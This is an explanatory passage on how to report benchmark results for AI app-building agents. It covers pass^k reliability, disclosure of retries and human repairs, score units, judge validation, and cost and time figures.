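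If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance p of success, pass^k would be pᵏ. For GPT-4o that gives 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The actual figure is 25%, probably mainly because tasks differ in difficulty. A model that nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others will have a much higher pass^8 than one with a 61% chance at each. Khanal and colleagues tested the assumption of equal, independent attempts in 23,392 runs by ten open models and found that it didn't hold. Evaluators can't work out reliability from a single-attempt score, so they need to repeat the runs.

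How much this matters depends on the buyer. A company that wants one booking service can have a model build it three times and keep the best version, if its tests can tell which is best. A platform like Replit serves many customers who each expect their first build to work, so consistency is more valuable than an occasional excellent result.

### What to publish with a score

A reader can't interpret a score without knowing whether the model or a person repaired the software before scoring. For example, repeated attempts with feedback tripled Claude 3.5's deployment rate on AWS. A report should give the number of attempts, the feedback the model received between them, and any changes a person made.

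A report should also state how applications that never started were scored. Excluding them raised the single agent's score in the six-application study from 15.7% to 34.5%. Vision2Web gives a project zero if it hasn't deployed within ten minutes, and counts a test as not passed if an earlier problem blocks it. *Vibe Code Bench* also fails a workflow when the judge times out or returns no usable verdict. This rule is defensible, but it counts some of the judge's failures against the application, so the report should include the number of such cases.

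A score should be reported with its unit, because the same name can refer to different things. In ViBench 2.0, pass@1 counts whole builds. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* reports a "Plan Pass@1" for the first ViBench, which counts test plans. In *Partial Routing*, Arya and Jain (2026) report the average plan score per application on the same benchmark. Handing some of the work to a cheaper model raised that score from 70.2 to 78.5, but an average can't show how many of the ten applications worked completely. Vaezipoor writes that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of the benchmark's "tasks" by May 2026. If those tasks are test plans, the figure isn't comparable with the 65% of whole products on ViBench 2.0.

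Strict benchmarks should record why a run failed. *ProductWebBench* (2026) passes a website-building run only if the agent finishes each stage within 12 turns and the final site passes 19 checks. An agent that needed 13 turns for one stage would fail even if its final site passed all 19 checks. The benchmark therefore keeps separate records of the finished site, what the agent preserved and which stages it completed in time.

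A report should state the number of builds separately from the number of gradings, since grading one build five times still tests only one build. It should also give the judge's name and version and say how closely its grades match human grades on a sample of the same applications, because changing the judge can change the scores completely.

Cost and time figures need the same care. Arya and Jain report $0.67 per build for their best setting, while *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* reports $10.47 per application on the same benchmark with a different set-up. Arya and Jain's method also requires about $30 of preparation. It saves 16 cents per build compared with the stronger model working alone, so the savings take nearly 190 builds to cover that cost. The harness study's 34 minutes per application includes grading, but the times in *Vibe Code Bench* don't.

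A report on the three invented applications could state all this in a few sentences. The model built each application once, for $24 in total, and nobody repaired them. All three started, and together they passed 63 of 100 tests. One passed all its tests. A browser agent graded each test once for another $15, and a person who rechecked 20 of the verdicts disagreed with one. If the report also included the table of results for each application, readers could calculate whichever of the four scores they need.
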